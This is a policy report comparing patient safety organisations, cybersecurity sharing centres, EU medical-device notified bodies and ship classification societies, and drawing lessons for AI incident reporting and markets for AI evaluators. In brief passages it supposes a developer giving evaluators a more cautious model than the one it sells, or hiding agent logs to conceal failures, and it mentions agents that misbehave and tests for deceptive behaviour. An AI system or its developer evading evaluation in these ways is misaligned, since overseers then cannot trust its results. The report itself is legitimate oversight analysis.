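1. The nurse describes the error in a part of the hospital's records reserved for PSO reports. The hospital documents the date.
2. Hospital staff investigate, add their analysis and send it to the PSO.
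3. The PSO compares the case with reports from its other members. It may find that nurses elsewhere have made the same mistake on the same pump, and recommend a lower maximum setting.
4. The PSO converts the report into AHRQ's standard format and sends it to the PSO Privacy Protection Center, which a contractor runs for AHRQ.
5. The center removes anything that could identify the patient, the nurse or the hospital, and passes the record to the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD).
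6. AHRQ publishes national statistics on medication errors, falls and other events.

Every transfer is voluntary, and many errors are never recorded in the first place. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that hospitals' own reporting and monitoring systems missed 49% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

### What the law keeps out of court

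The Act protects "patient safety work product", which covers reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it, as well as the PSO's own analysis. A patient who sues generally can't obtain this material or use it as evidence, and neither can a licensing board that wants to discipline the nurse. Journalists can't get it through a freedom of information request.

Confidentiality has exceptions. A court can release the material for a criminal case only after a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital can also tell the Food and Drug Administration about a faulty pump.

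The patient's medical record is never work product, even if the hospital sends a copy to a PSO. In the pump case, the patient's lawyer could still obtain the record of the dose and question the nurse, but could not read the hospital's analysis of why the mistake happened. Unlike NASA's waiver, the PSO privilege does not exempt anyone from penalties, and the hospital remains liable for the error.

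Experts at one patient safety group told the US health department's inspector general that hospitals may be abusing the legal privilege by reporting events to a patient safety organisation (PSO) solely to hide them from patients and families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. Patients have little say in the scheme, and most of the five PSOs interviewed do not accept reports from them.

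### When a state wants the same report

Many states require hospitals to document or report serious errors. If a hospital writes one report and uses it for both the state and its PSO, it is unclear whether the federal privilege applies.

The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the federal privilege for material sent to patient safety organisations (PSOs) does not protect reports that hospitals create to comply with state law. In 2016 it accepted that documents made solely for a PSO are privileged, and added that a hospital may store information in its protected system but must still meet its state and federal reporting duties. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court reached a conclusion similar to Kentucky's 2014 ruling. According to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the US Supreme Court declined to review either the 2014 ruling or the Florida one.

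HHS had anticipated part of this problem. Its final rules, published in the Federal Register as *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), explained that hospitals could usually meet other reporting duties from their original records. A cautious hospital therefore keeps two sets of documents. In the pump case, it would write a factual report for the state, which a court might see, and a separate analysis for the PSO.

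This is extra work, and hospitals still can't be sure that a court will agree with them about which material is privileged. One PSO told the inspector general that some Florida hospitals had held back from reporting safety information because of this uncertainty. State inspectors acting for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, have sometimes asked hospitals for material the hospitals believed was privileged.

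### What hospitals thought of their PSOs

The first official evaluation came too early to judge the scheme. In 2009 GAO interviewed officials from 17 randomly chosen PSOs and found that only four had contracts with hospitals or other care providers. Three had begun to receive data or give feedback. Some were still setting their fees, and others were waiting for AHRQ to finish its standard format.

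The inspector general's 2019 report has much better evidence. The inspector general's office surveyed a random sample of general hospitals in 2018, and 474 (79%) replied. The office also surveyed every listed PSO, and 74 of the 82 replied. An estimated 59% of hospitals worked with a PSO, and 97% of those found it valuable, though only half called it very valuable. Four-fifths said their PSO's feedback had helped prevent further errors.

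One hospital fixed a faulty medical device after its PSO warned members about it. Hospitals also liked "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from several hospitals discuss errors. One PSO's membership had quadrupled since it introduced them. It said that members who hesitated to submit reports "will talk in a protected environment". But these meetings may help the staff who attend without adding anything to a database.

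These results measure hospitals' opinions, and HHS OIG did not check them against patient records. Hospitals that had stayed with a PSO were also likely to think well of it. Among hospitals that did not take part, 97% gave overlap with other safety programmes as a reason, and 87% mentioned the workload. Nearly three-quarters were unsure about the legal protection.

PSOs can also specialise. In AHRQ's 2023 survey, 44 PSOs said they worked with hospitals, and 13 of them concentrated on particular fields, such as surgery, neurology or rehabilitation. The number of hospitals per PSO ranged from one to 946, with a median of 47, which is enough for a PSO to notice an error that several of its members had made.

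### How little reached the national database

The national database took far longer to build than the list of PSOs. AHRQ told GAO that it expected the NPSD to start receiving hospital data in February 2011. The privacy center was ready for reports in 2012, but by 2017 it had released none to the NPSD, because removing identifying details had made the data less useful. AHRQ launched the public website in June 2019, almost 14 years after the Act.

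By then, the scheme had collected 1.8 million records, but only 18 PSOs had contributed, and three of them had supplied 87% of the total. Participation did not improve much. In each year from 2010 to 2022, between three and 13 PSOs submitted data.

HHS OIG counts 200,110 reports to the NPSD in 2022, while one PSO alone said it collected 500,000 a year. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* give 318,773 reports for 2020, 481,300 for 2021 and only 59,565 for 2022. The two sources may count different things, but either figure for 2022 is small for a country with thousands of hospitals. With so few contributors, one PSO's decision to submit or withhold its data could probably change the national total substantially.

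By the end of 2025, the database had grown to 3,766,017 events, according to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*. That is about 1.1 million more than the chartbook total three years earlier, which suggests that an average of about 380,000 were added each year. However, Press Ganey (2026), a health care company with its own PSO, reports that it drew on more than 870,000 safety events from 2025 alone.

Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report to a single system, which received 326,672 reports in 2025 and holds more than 5.8 million, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). The state therefore has more records than the national database. This may be due more to compulsory reporting than to having a single recipient. Kepner and Jones caution that a rise or fall in the number of reports may only reflect how people report, which is also true in aviation.

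### Why PSOs kept their reports

AHRQ can remove a PSO from the list, but it can't make one submit data to the NPSD. PSOs therefore decide whether contributing is worth the effort, and most see little benefit. Converting reports takes staff time, and PSOs mostly get back broad national trends. A chart of how many medication errors others reported does little to help a hospital prevent another pump error.

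Using the standard format adds to the cost. AHRQ's Common Formats define each type of event and list the details to record, so that "fall" means the same thing in Ohio and Texas. PSOs don't have to use them, but the NPSD accepts only data in these formats. In the 2018 survey, 31 of 74 PSOs neither used the formats nor converted their data into them.

A reporting format with the right amount of detail for one kind of hospital can have too much or too little for another. Forty of the 74 PSOs said the Common Formats captured too little information, and 31 said they captured too much. A rehabilitation hospital, for example, would want to know whether a patient fell during physiotherapy, which a form designed for general hospitals might not record. One PSO said as many as 80% of its events were classified as "other", which makes them of little use for comparison.

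The inspector general recommended in 2019 that the NPSD accept other formats too. AHRQ declined at the time, citing technical difficulties. It has since found a partial remedy for the "other" category. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* describe an AI analysis that looked for common themes in the written descriptions from 57,234 reports in that category.

Even the PSOs that use the Common Formats often alter them. Of five PSOs that the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 report, four used modified versions and one did not use the formats at all. PSOs also disagree about which harms count as preventable, so their combined figures could be misleading.

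Mistrust is the other main reason. Some hospitals fear that HHS, which also oversees Medicare, will see their reports in the NPSD and penalise them, although neither AHRQ nor the rest of HHS can see identifiable reports that PSOs send to the privacy center. Hospitals that trust their own PSO may not trust a government database.

HHS OIG concluded that after 20 years the programme had important successes in some regions and health systems but had "fallen short in advancing patient safety nationwide". Medicare patients' risk of harm in hospital fell only slightly, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018. This is weak evidence against PSOs, because many other factors affect the rate and there is little research on the programme as a whole.

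The inspector general made four recommendations. By March 2026 AHRQ had completed two, on involving patients and on explaining how it protects data, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*. The other two, which would do more for national learning, were to align the programme with other safety work, including common definitions of harm, and to use newer technology to gather and analyse data. Both remained open, with an update due in March 2027.

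### What happens to the reports when a PSO closes

A PSO that loses its listing may hold years of confidential reports. The privilege continues to protect them. If AHRQ has revoked the listing, the PSO must take all reasonable steps to tell the hospitals it served, and must confirm to AHRQ within 15 days that it has done so. It then has 90 days from the date of delisting to do one or more of the following:

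- transfer the reports to another PSO that agrees to take them, if the hospital that sent them approves;
- return them to the hospital;
- destroy them, if returning them is not practicable.

Anything hospitals send in the 30 days after a revocation has the same protection as before. A PSO that gives up its status voluntarily must warn its members to stop reporting, because the Act will not protect anything they send after the closing date. It must also plan what to do with its records, following the same three options as far as practicable.

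When a PSO closes, these rules protect the confidentiality of its reports better than the knowledge gained from pooling them. If a PSO with 50 member hospitals returns each hospital's reports, nobody has the full set in which the PSO could see patterns. Transferring the reports to another PSO avoids this only if enough hospitals agree. Sending de-identified copies to the NPSD before closing would preserve some of the evidence, but the rules do not require it.

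### How cybersecurity divides the work by industry

Cybersecurity also has many organisations that receive reports, but most companies have less choice among them. The industry centres, called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive. A bank would normally join the financial centre, and an electricity company would join the electricity one.

Suppose criminals email a bank's staff a new kind of malicious software. The bank sends the centre a technical description, and analysts there warn the other members, often within hours. Each message is labelled to show how widely a recipient may share it. A strict label might limit a warning to the people in one meeting, while a looser one lets a member tell its suppliers.

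This arrangement keeps most of an industry's warnings in one place, so banks don't have to search several centres for warnings about the same attack. It also lets analysts specialise. But membership usually costs money, and companies outside the centre may hear about a threat late or not at all. The centre for US state and local governments offered free membership with federal support, but began charging after that funding ended in September 2025. The fees are hardest on small towns with few security staff.

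Attackers also move between industries, so centres need to warn one another. Sharing is easier for a bank than for a hospital, because the bank is mostly describing what a criminal did, while the hospital is describing its own staff's mistake. If the proposed AI centre also took reports of agents that misbehave without an attacker, it might need stronger legal protection than earlier centres.

### Lessons for AI incident reporting

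Patient safety organisations (PSOs) offer AI regulators a good model for earning trust. A hospital can choose to report to a PSO that has no power over it, knows its field and gives it useful advice in return. AI reporting bodies could offer the same to hospitals or banks that use AI agents, and a hospital that disliked its first choice could try another.

A government that designates several AI reporting bodies would be making a mistake if it let them choose whether to forward de-identified records to a shared database. It could instead make forwarding a condition of designation. Some companies might report less candidly as a result, given how hospitals regard the NPSD, so they would need to trust the intermediary that removes identifying details.

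AHRQ listed its first PSOs in November 2008 but did not issue the paper version of the hospital format until September 2009. Of the 17 PSOs that GAO interviewed, 13 had already provided some safety services before they were listed, and some had their own reporting systems to adapt. AI regulators could instead agree on a short set of compulsory fields, such as the model, the date, the type of failure and the harm, before they approve any bodies. Each body could then add the details its specialists need.

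Letting reporters choose where to send their reports also works better when there are many reporters. A PSO with 47 hospitals can spot a problem they share, but if a handful of frontier developers divided their reports among five bodies, each body might hear from only one or two developers. Having several recipients would therefore make more sense for the thousands of organisations that use AI than for the few companies that train the most capable models.

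Finally, an AI law would have to separate protected analysis from ordinary evidence. Under the PSO rules, the medical record stays available to patients and courts whatever the hospital tells its PSO. The closest AI equivalent to the medical record is the log of what an agent did. If a developer could make its logs confidential by sending them to a reporting body, it could hide evidence of a failure from the people harmed and from the agencies that must receive incident reports. A safer rule would protect the developer's analysis of the failure and leave the logs open to investigators.

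## How do governments keep many product and ship inspectors to one standard?

In the European Union, a private inspector in one country can approve a heart valve for sale in all the others, and another can certify that an oil tanker is fit for sea. Manufacturers and shipowners choose and pay these inspectors. Governments try to keep the inspectors to one standard by examining them before approving them and every few years afterwards, and by making them share information about customers who switch inspectors. This has only partly worked. Tighter rules for medical devices probably improved inspections, but for several years there were too few inspectors to do them.

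### One certificate for the whole market

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. A company that makes sticking plasters can usually check its own product, but one that makes heart valves must hire a notified body, which reviews the design documents and clinical evidence. The body also audits the company's quality system, meaning the procedures that should make every valve match the approved design. If the valve passes, the body issues a certificate that lets the manufacturer sell the valve throughout the EU.

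Article 35 of the current law, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified Bodies*, requires each member state to appoint an authority to assess, designate and monitor its own notified bodies, including their subcontractors and subsidiaries.

A Slovak body's certificate is as valid in France as a French one. France can act against a device that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't demand a second inspection just because it doubts the Slovak inspectors. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need 27 separate approvals, but French patients depend on how well Slovakia supervises its inspectors.

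Until the 2010s the rules on designation were short, and countries applied them differently. A manufacturer with a weak product could look abroad for a faster or more lenient body. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a Chinese company with a hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn for safety reasons. They offered the implant to several notified bodies, and at least one indicated that it would approve the design. The experiment showed that a manufacturer could find a lenient body, but not how many manufacturers did. Measuring that requires the kind of comparison that economists have made in other industries.

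### The breast-implant scandal

In March 2010 French government inspectors visited the factory of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and found that it was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

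TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited PIP since 1997. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, hid the industrial silicone and showed them paperwork for the approved gel. The auditors' job was to check the quality system and the design file, and they did not test implants from the production line.

Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed PIP's fraud. The patients' lawyers argued that PIP's purchase records would have exposed it, because the company bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeals court still found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

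There is little evidence that PIP chose a weak inspector, though people often cite it as an example of a manufacturer doing so. Its inspector, TÜV Rheinland, was a large, established body in a country with a strong inspection industry. The case does show that a dishonest company can defeat an audit if it knows the date and the inspector looks mainly at documents. An AI developer could similarly give an evaluator a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells.

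### What changed after PIP

The European Commission acted before the law changed. In 2013 it began sending experts from other countries to help assess notified bodies, and it recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation then wrote both into a much longer set of requirements. A body that wants a designation now goes through a *joint assessment*:

1. The body applies to its national authority, which reviews the application and writes a preliminary report.
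2. The Commission appoints a team, normally of three people. One comes from the Commission and two come from other member states.
3. The team and the national authority examine the body's documents and visit its offices together.
4. The body corrects any shortcomings they find.
5. A group of representatives from all the national authorities makes a recommendation.
6. The home country decides. It has to justify itself in writing if it departs from the recommendation, and the other countries can object.

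Existing notified bodies had to go through the whole procedure as if they were new. A joint team also had to return for a full reassessment after three years and then every four years. The Commission later changed this to every five years.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) also made checks on manufacturers stricter. It requires notified bodies to have procedures for unannounced audits and for comparing sampled devices with the technical documents. They should make an unannounced visit to every manufacturer they certify at least once every five years. Under these rules, an inspector at PIP could have taken an implant off the production line and had a laboratory test the gel.

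The law also makes it harder for manufacturers to shop around among notified bodies. They can't apply to two at once for the same assessment. If a body refuses an application or the manufacturer withdraws it, the body must record this where other notified bodies can see it.

### From about 80 bodies to 18

In the early 2010s the EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices. The first joint assessments led some to give up the work, and fewer than 60 were left by the time the 2017 regulation came in. Only 18 had qualified under the new rules by the end of 2020.

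Some bodies merged and others decided that the work no longer paid, so the reform did not necessarily remove 60 bad inspectors. Brexit ended the EU status of the British bodies, including BSI's London office, which had been the first to qualify. BSI kept its EU business by moving it to a Dutch subsidiary.

The table shows how slowly capacity returned. The figures come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Team-NB is the notified bodies' trade association, and its members had issued about four-fifths of all certificates by the end of 2025. The application and certificate counts are running totals for members only.

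| End of year | Designated bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Devices already on sale also needed new certificates, which caused most of the alarm. BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022) reported that more than 17,000 old certificates would expire by the end of 2024. Pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one, and the gap was widening.

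Hospitals risked losing working devices because nobody was free to re-examine them. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the re-examination deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. It made similar extensions for diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the repeated extensions as a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place.

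The extensions also meant that patients kept receiving devices that inspectors had approved under the looser rules, so the reform took longest to reach the products that had prompted it.

### The position in 2026

The shortage has eased. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies, 52 of which can assess devices other than diagnostic tests. By the end of February 2026, those 52 had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates.

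The applications include 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, as well as some that manufacturers withdrew or the bodies refused. One application can also lead to several certificates. The difference of almost 15,000 between the two figures is therefore not the number of devices waiting for a decision.

Certification is still slow. Half of the bodies that had certified both a product and its maker's quality system took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and another two-fifths took longer. Manufacturers are partly responsible, because at 38 of the 52 bodies, no more than half of the submissions arrived with all the necessary documents.

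Each company also has fewer bodies to choose from than the total number, because each body may assess only the types of device in its designation. The most common reason bodies gave for refusing an application was that the device fell outside that scope. They gave this reason 156 times and cited a lack of resources 30 times.

Notified bodies even show signs of spare capacity. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that they employed fewer people in 2025 because they had less work. The change from a severe shortage took about five years, and the bodies had to hire and train staff for a peak that didn't last.

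### Why inspectors still differ

Joint assessment has not made the bodies work alike. The Commission's evaluation of the 2017 rules found that patients were beginning to benefit from safer devices and more openness, but that designation was slow and fragmented, and that national authorities and notified bodies still applied the law differently. In draft rules on the bodies' procedures, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the requirements on price quotations, timelines and recertification. A joint team can establish that a body has competent staff and a sound procedure, but it does not oversee the staff's later decisions, such as how they judge a borderline clinical study.

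Under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, experts from the Commission and other countries would help routinely monitor notified bodies, not just help designate them. The bodies' coordination group would also report directly to the group of national authorities. The Commission estimates that the package would save more than €3 billion a year.

Much of that saving would come from fewer checks. The proposal would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews that depend on the device's risk. According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, a notified body would read the technical documents for only one representative device in each group of medium-risk products, and could audit remotely. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that some companies saw the yearly sampling of documents as work with no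 obvious safety benefit.

The sharpest disagreement is over surprise visits. In July 2026 the notified bodies warned in an open letter that the proposal would largely abolish these visits. Joachim Bühler, who heads a German inspectors' association, argued in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* that authorities would often discover defects only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. The association also complained that the changes threatened the bodies' finances, so it has a stake in keeping the audits. BEUC, a consumer group that earns nothing from audits, also wants inspectors to be able to arrive without a specific cause, according to its *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026).

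Manufacturers reply that inspectors should spend their time where the risk is. MedTech Europe's *MDR IVDR revision proportionate life cycle oversight* (2026) argues that notified bodies could decide which companies to visit based on compliance history and problems reported after sale. That seems sensible if inspectors have this information. In August 2026, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that a trade group was still asking for notified bodies to have access to the EU's device database for this purpose.

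The PIP case is a reason to keep at least some random visits. A French inspection prompted by reports of ruptured implants did catch the company, but only after years of fraud. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Ship inspectors whom the owners pay

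Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which must make sure that the ship meets international safety and pollution rules. Few countries have enough surveyors in the world's ports to do this themselves, so most authorise *classification societies* to do it for them. These are private organisations, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, that inspect ships during construction and at regular intervals afterwards.

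A society issues two kinds of certificate. A *class certificate* confirms that the ship meets the society's own technical rules, and insurers usually want to see one. A *statutory certificate*, which the society issues on the flag state's behalf, confirms that the ship meets the international conventions.

The shipowner picks the classification society and pays its fees. If a surveyor orders an expensive repair, the owner can threaten to take the ship, or a whole fleet, to a competitor. The society has a reason to resist, because insurers and charterers may stop trusting its certificates if ships it has certified keep sinking, but a disaster is less certain than the yearly fee.

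Two oil spills turned this into a political issue in Europe. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship, which it took over from Bureau Veritas in 1998. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

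The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, suffered hull damage in a storm off north-western Spain in November 2002. It broke up six days later and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship, but a US appeals court ruled in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness.

The *Erika* case is therefore much better evidence of a failed inspection than the *Prestige* case, but neither proves that a surveyor was lenient with a ship to keep the owner's business. The EU tightened its rules after the *Erika* anyway, and replaced them in 2009 with the current system.

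### Recognition and penalties

An EU country may authorise only classification societies that the European Commission has recognised. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), a member state puts a society forward, and the Commission assesses it together with that state. This is more centralised than the system for medical devices, where each country designates its own bodies. The Commission can limit its recognition to certain types or sizes of ship if the society has not shown that it can handle others.

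A classification society needs long experience, its own published technical rules and enough surveyors to cover the world. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control it, and neither the society nor its surveyors may inspect a ship if they have business, personal or family links to the owner. Owners pay the society, but it can't depend substantially on one company for its revenue, so no single owner can ruin it by leaving. AI evaluators would find this revenue rule hard to meet, since a specialist in frontier models has only a handful of possible clients.

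The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years. It can visit regional offices and inspect ships at random, and owners have to accept this as a condition of getting a certificate. It can respond to poor work in several ways:

- It can order the society to correct the problem by a deadline.
- It can impose fines for serious or repeated failures that reveal deep flaws in how the society works, or for misleading the Commission.
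- If the society delays the corrections, it can add penalty payments until they are complete.
- It must withdraw recognition if repeated and serious failures make the society an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment.

Fines and penalty payments together may not exceed 5% of the society's average annual turnover from this work over the previous three years. A society whose turnover from this work averaged €400 million a year could pay up to €20 million. A society also loses its recognition if it tries to get an insurer to cover the fine. Under the AI laws described earlier, by contrast, an authority can mostly only suspend or remove an evaluator. An authority with only such drastic penalties may hesitate to use them, especially if there are few other evaluators.

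The European Commission judges classification societies partly on how their ships perform. When a foreign ship enters a European port, government inspectors, whom the owner doesn't choose, can board it and detain it if they find serious defects. Their records can show which societies keep certifying ships that inspectors later detain. There is no check quite this direct for medical devices, because a device may fail inside a patient and for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

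### What happens when a ship changes society

Suppose a classification society's surveyor finds corrosion in a ballast tank on a 20-year-old cargo ship and tells the owner to replace the steel by June. In July, the owner still hasn't done the work and applies to another society.

The old society has to hand over the ship's complete history, including overdue inspections and repairs and any restrictions on how the ship may operate. The new society can't issue certificates until the owner has replaced the steel as the old society specified. It must then tell the old society what the owner did, and where and when. Because the ship is more than 15 years old, the two societies also have to follow extra precautions they have agreed on.

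If a ship changes classification society for safety reasons, the flag state can ask for a full inspection first. Societies must also report transfers, suspensions and overdue repairs within 72 hours to a database that port inspectors use. They must publish most of this information on their websites.

The shipowner can still switch inspectors over price or poor service, but can't avoid the repair by doing so. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer's previous evaluator to give its unresolved findings to the next one. If the first evaluator had found that a model helped beginners with dangerous biology, the second would have to confirm that the developer had fixed the problem before issuing a favourable report. Neither California's SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act has such a rule.

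### When one society must accept another's certificate

A ship contains thousands of certified parts, such as pumps, cables and valves. If each society insisted on certifying a pump itself, the manufacturer would pay for the same tests several times. The regulation therefore requires societies to agree on when they will accept one another's certificates for materials, equipment and components.

The societies must take the strictest standard as their reference, which protects against a race to the bottom. If serious safety reasons keep them from agreeing on a part, they must state those reasons. A surveyor who finds that a pump doesn't match its certificate can refuse to let it on board, and the surveyor's society must immediately tell the others why.

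Each society stays responsible for what it certifies and does not have to accept another's verdict on a whole ship. This may be a good model for AI. One evaluator could accept another's test of a narrow safeguard, such as a filter for malicious code, without accepting the other's judgement that the whole system is safe. The evaluator accepting the test would still have to check that the filter works the same way in the new system.

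### A quality body that the societies had to create

The regulation required the recognised societies to set up a joint body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality systems. The societies did so, but the body has to be able to act independently of them. It frequently checks each society against ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and recommends improvements to individual societies or to all of them. It also has to give its findings to flag states and the Commission, particularly if safety may have suffered.

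This gives the Commission regular information between its own assessments and lets societies learn from one another's mistakes. But the body depends on the societies for its existence, which creates a conflict of interest and is presumably why the Commission periodically assesses it too. Checking quality management also has limits, because a society could keep perfect records of surveys that its surveyors carried out badly.

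### Who checks the accreditors?

Accreditors, too, have to show that they are competent. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17011, requires them to be impartial, employ qualified assessors, watch applicants at work and deal with complaints.

Accreditors check one another against a common standard through peer evaluation. In Europe, a team from several countries' accreditation bodies visits another country's accreditor, reads a sample of its files, interviews its staff and goes with them on assessments. If the accreditor passes, authorities across the EU must treat its certificates as equivalent to those of their own accreditor. Accreditors worldwide have similar agreements, so a laboratory in Brazil can often have its test reports accepted in Germany.

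A visiting team can find out that an accreditor sends unqualified assessors, skips visits or ignores its own findings, but it is much less likely to find out that a certificate is wrong. In a case like PIP, the notified body audits the factory where the silicone is, the accreditor samples the notified body's work, and the visiting team samples the accreditor's, so all three could follow their procedures and still miss the fraud.

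Peer evaluation has two further weaknesses. The visitors know that the accreditor they criticise may help to evaluate them in a few years. They also share its assumptions, so if the standard leaves something out, they will probably all miss it. This would be a serious problem for AI evaluation, which has few settled methods. An accreditor could confirm that a laboratory ran its test for deceptive behaviour exactly as written, but finding out whether the result means much would take other evidence, such as several laboratories testing the same model.

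A notified body for medical devices can submit an accreditation certificate as evidence, but the joint team still does its own assessment.

### Strict entry and the weakest inspector

The medical device reforms show a risk for governments that plan to make AI evaluation compulsory. If a government sets a high standard and a fixed deadline, and too few bodies qualify in time, it has to keep products off the market or let them through unchecked. The EU extended its deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the requirement would instead start only once one evaluator has a licence, but that evaluator could still have a long queue.

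It would help to designate evaluators well before anyone has to use them, and to begin with the riskiest systems. Lowering the entry standard would add evaluators faster, but it could also let in a lax one. Under mutual recognition, a company with a dangerous product needs approval from only one body, so it could go to the lax one even if all the others were strict.

More thorough checks at entry would help keep the tenth body out, but they can't guarantee that a body stays strict once it has customers to lose. The ship rules deal with this better because they also take results into account. An AI regulator could do the same by testing a random sample of released models itself, regardless of who had evaluated them, and recording which evaluators had missed serious problems. This would take far fewer government specialists than evaluating every model and give evaluators a reason to worry about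 more than keeping their clients.

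## Does letting developers choose their evaluator lower standards?

Letting companies choose their evaluator has often lowered standards in other industries, although the effect ranges from barely measurable to large. When researchers in India stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors and began checking the auditors' work, false reports fell by 80%. In New York, an extra competitor nearby made vehicle-testing stations only slightly more likely to pass a car. The evidence about AI comes mostly from theoretical models, which leave out the developer's choice between competing evaluators.

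### Why a paying client may get an easier test

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator expects to keep the contract for five years. The evaluator's staff find borderline signs that a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen. If they issue a warning, they think there is an even chance that Larkfield will hire someone else. A warning would therefore cost the evaluator an expected $5 million, half of the contract's $10 million value.

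The evaluator could also call the result inconclusive. It estimates a 5% chance that this leniency would be exposed, which would destroy its $40 million business. The expected cost of leniency is therefore $2 million, so the lenient report is cheaper.

Even without a bribe, an evaluator can favour a developer by running fewer tests or describing weak evidence as no evidence. Developers then move from strict evaluators to lenient ones, so the market becomes more lenient even if no individual evaluator changes its behaviour. SB 813's ban on pay that depends on the result doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, because evaluators still want to keep their clients.

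The argument fails if Larkfield wants a strict evaluator, perhaps because its customers or insurers trust no other kind. It also fails if Larkfield can't switch evaluators, or if exposure is likely enough. In the example, a 20% chance of exposure would raise the expected cost of leniency to $8 million, and the evaluator would do better to issue the warning.

### The case for a market in private regulators

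Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, believe that governments can put this competition to good use. Their proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
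3. Each AI company buys regulatory services from one of them. The private regulator supervises its clients with methods of its own, such as risk assessment tools or complaints procedures.
4. The government checks that the private regulators are achieving the outcomes.

The AI company still chooses and pays its private regulator. But the government has fixed the public goals, so regulators compete on price and on finding better ways to achieve those goals, not on how far they achieve them. A regulator that invented a cheap, reliable test for deceptive behaviour could win clients without lowering the standard.

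Hadfield and Clark write in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private regulators could serve countries with different requirements without coordinating their work globally. They accept that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

The effect on standards depends heavily on whether the government can observe the harm that regulators are meant to prevent. It can count crashes involving self-driving cars and take away the licence of a private regulator whose clients crash too often. But it can't wait for several engineered pandemics to learn which regulators were lax about biological risk. For dangers like that, the government has to judge the regulators' methods instead, and a regulator could again attract clients by being less strict.

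### How honest evaluators can produce a misleading result

Evaluator shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose Larkfield's model is dangerous, and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If Larkfield privately commissions five evaluations, the chance that all five find the danger is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least one evaluation misses it, and Larkfield can publish that result while keeping the others secret.

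Now suppose the law requires Larkfield to publish all five evaluations, and one warning is enough to stop the release. The danger goes unnoticed only if all five evaluators miss it, which happens 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if each evaluator also has a 10% chance of flagging a safe model, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time.

The table adds a compromise in which it takes three warnings to stop a release.

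| Rule | A dangerous model looks clean | A safe model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, published | 20% | 10% |
| Five evaluations, developer publishes the best | 67% | 0.001% |
| Five evaluations, all published, one warning is enough | 0.03% | 41% |
| Five evaluations, all published, three warnings needed | 6% | 0.9% |

Shopping for an evaluator also makes a clean report much less informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. A clean result from a single honest evaluation lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. If the developer picked that result from five evaluations, the chance falls only to 7%.

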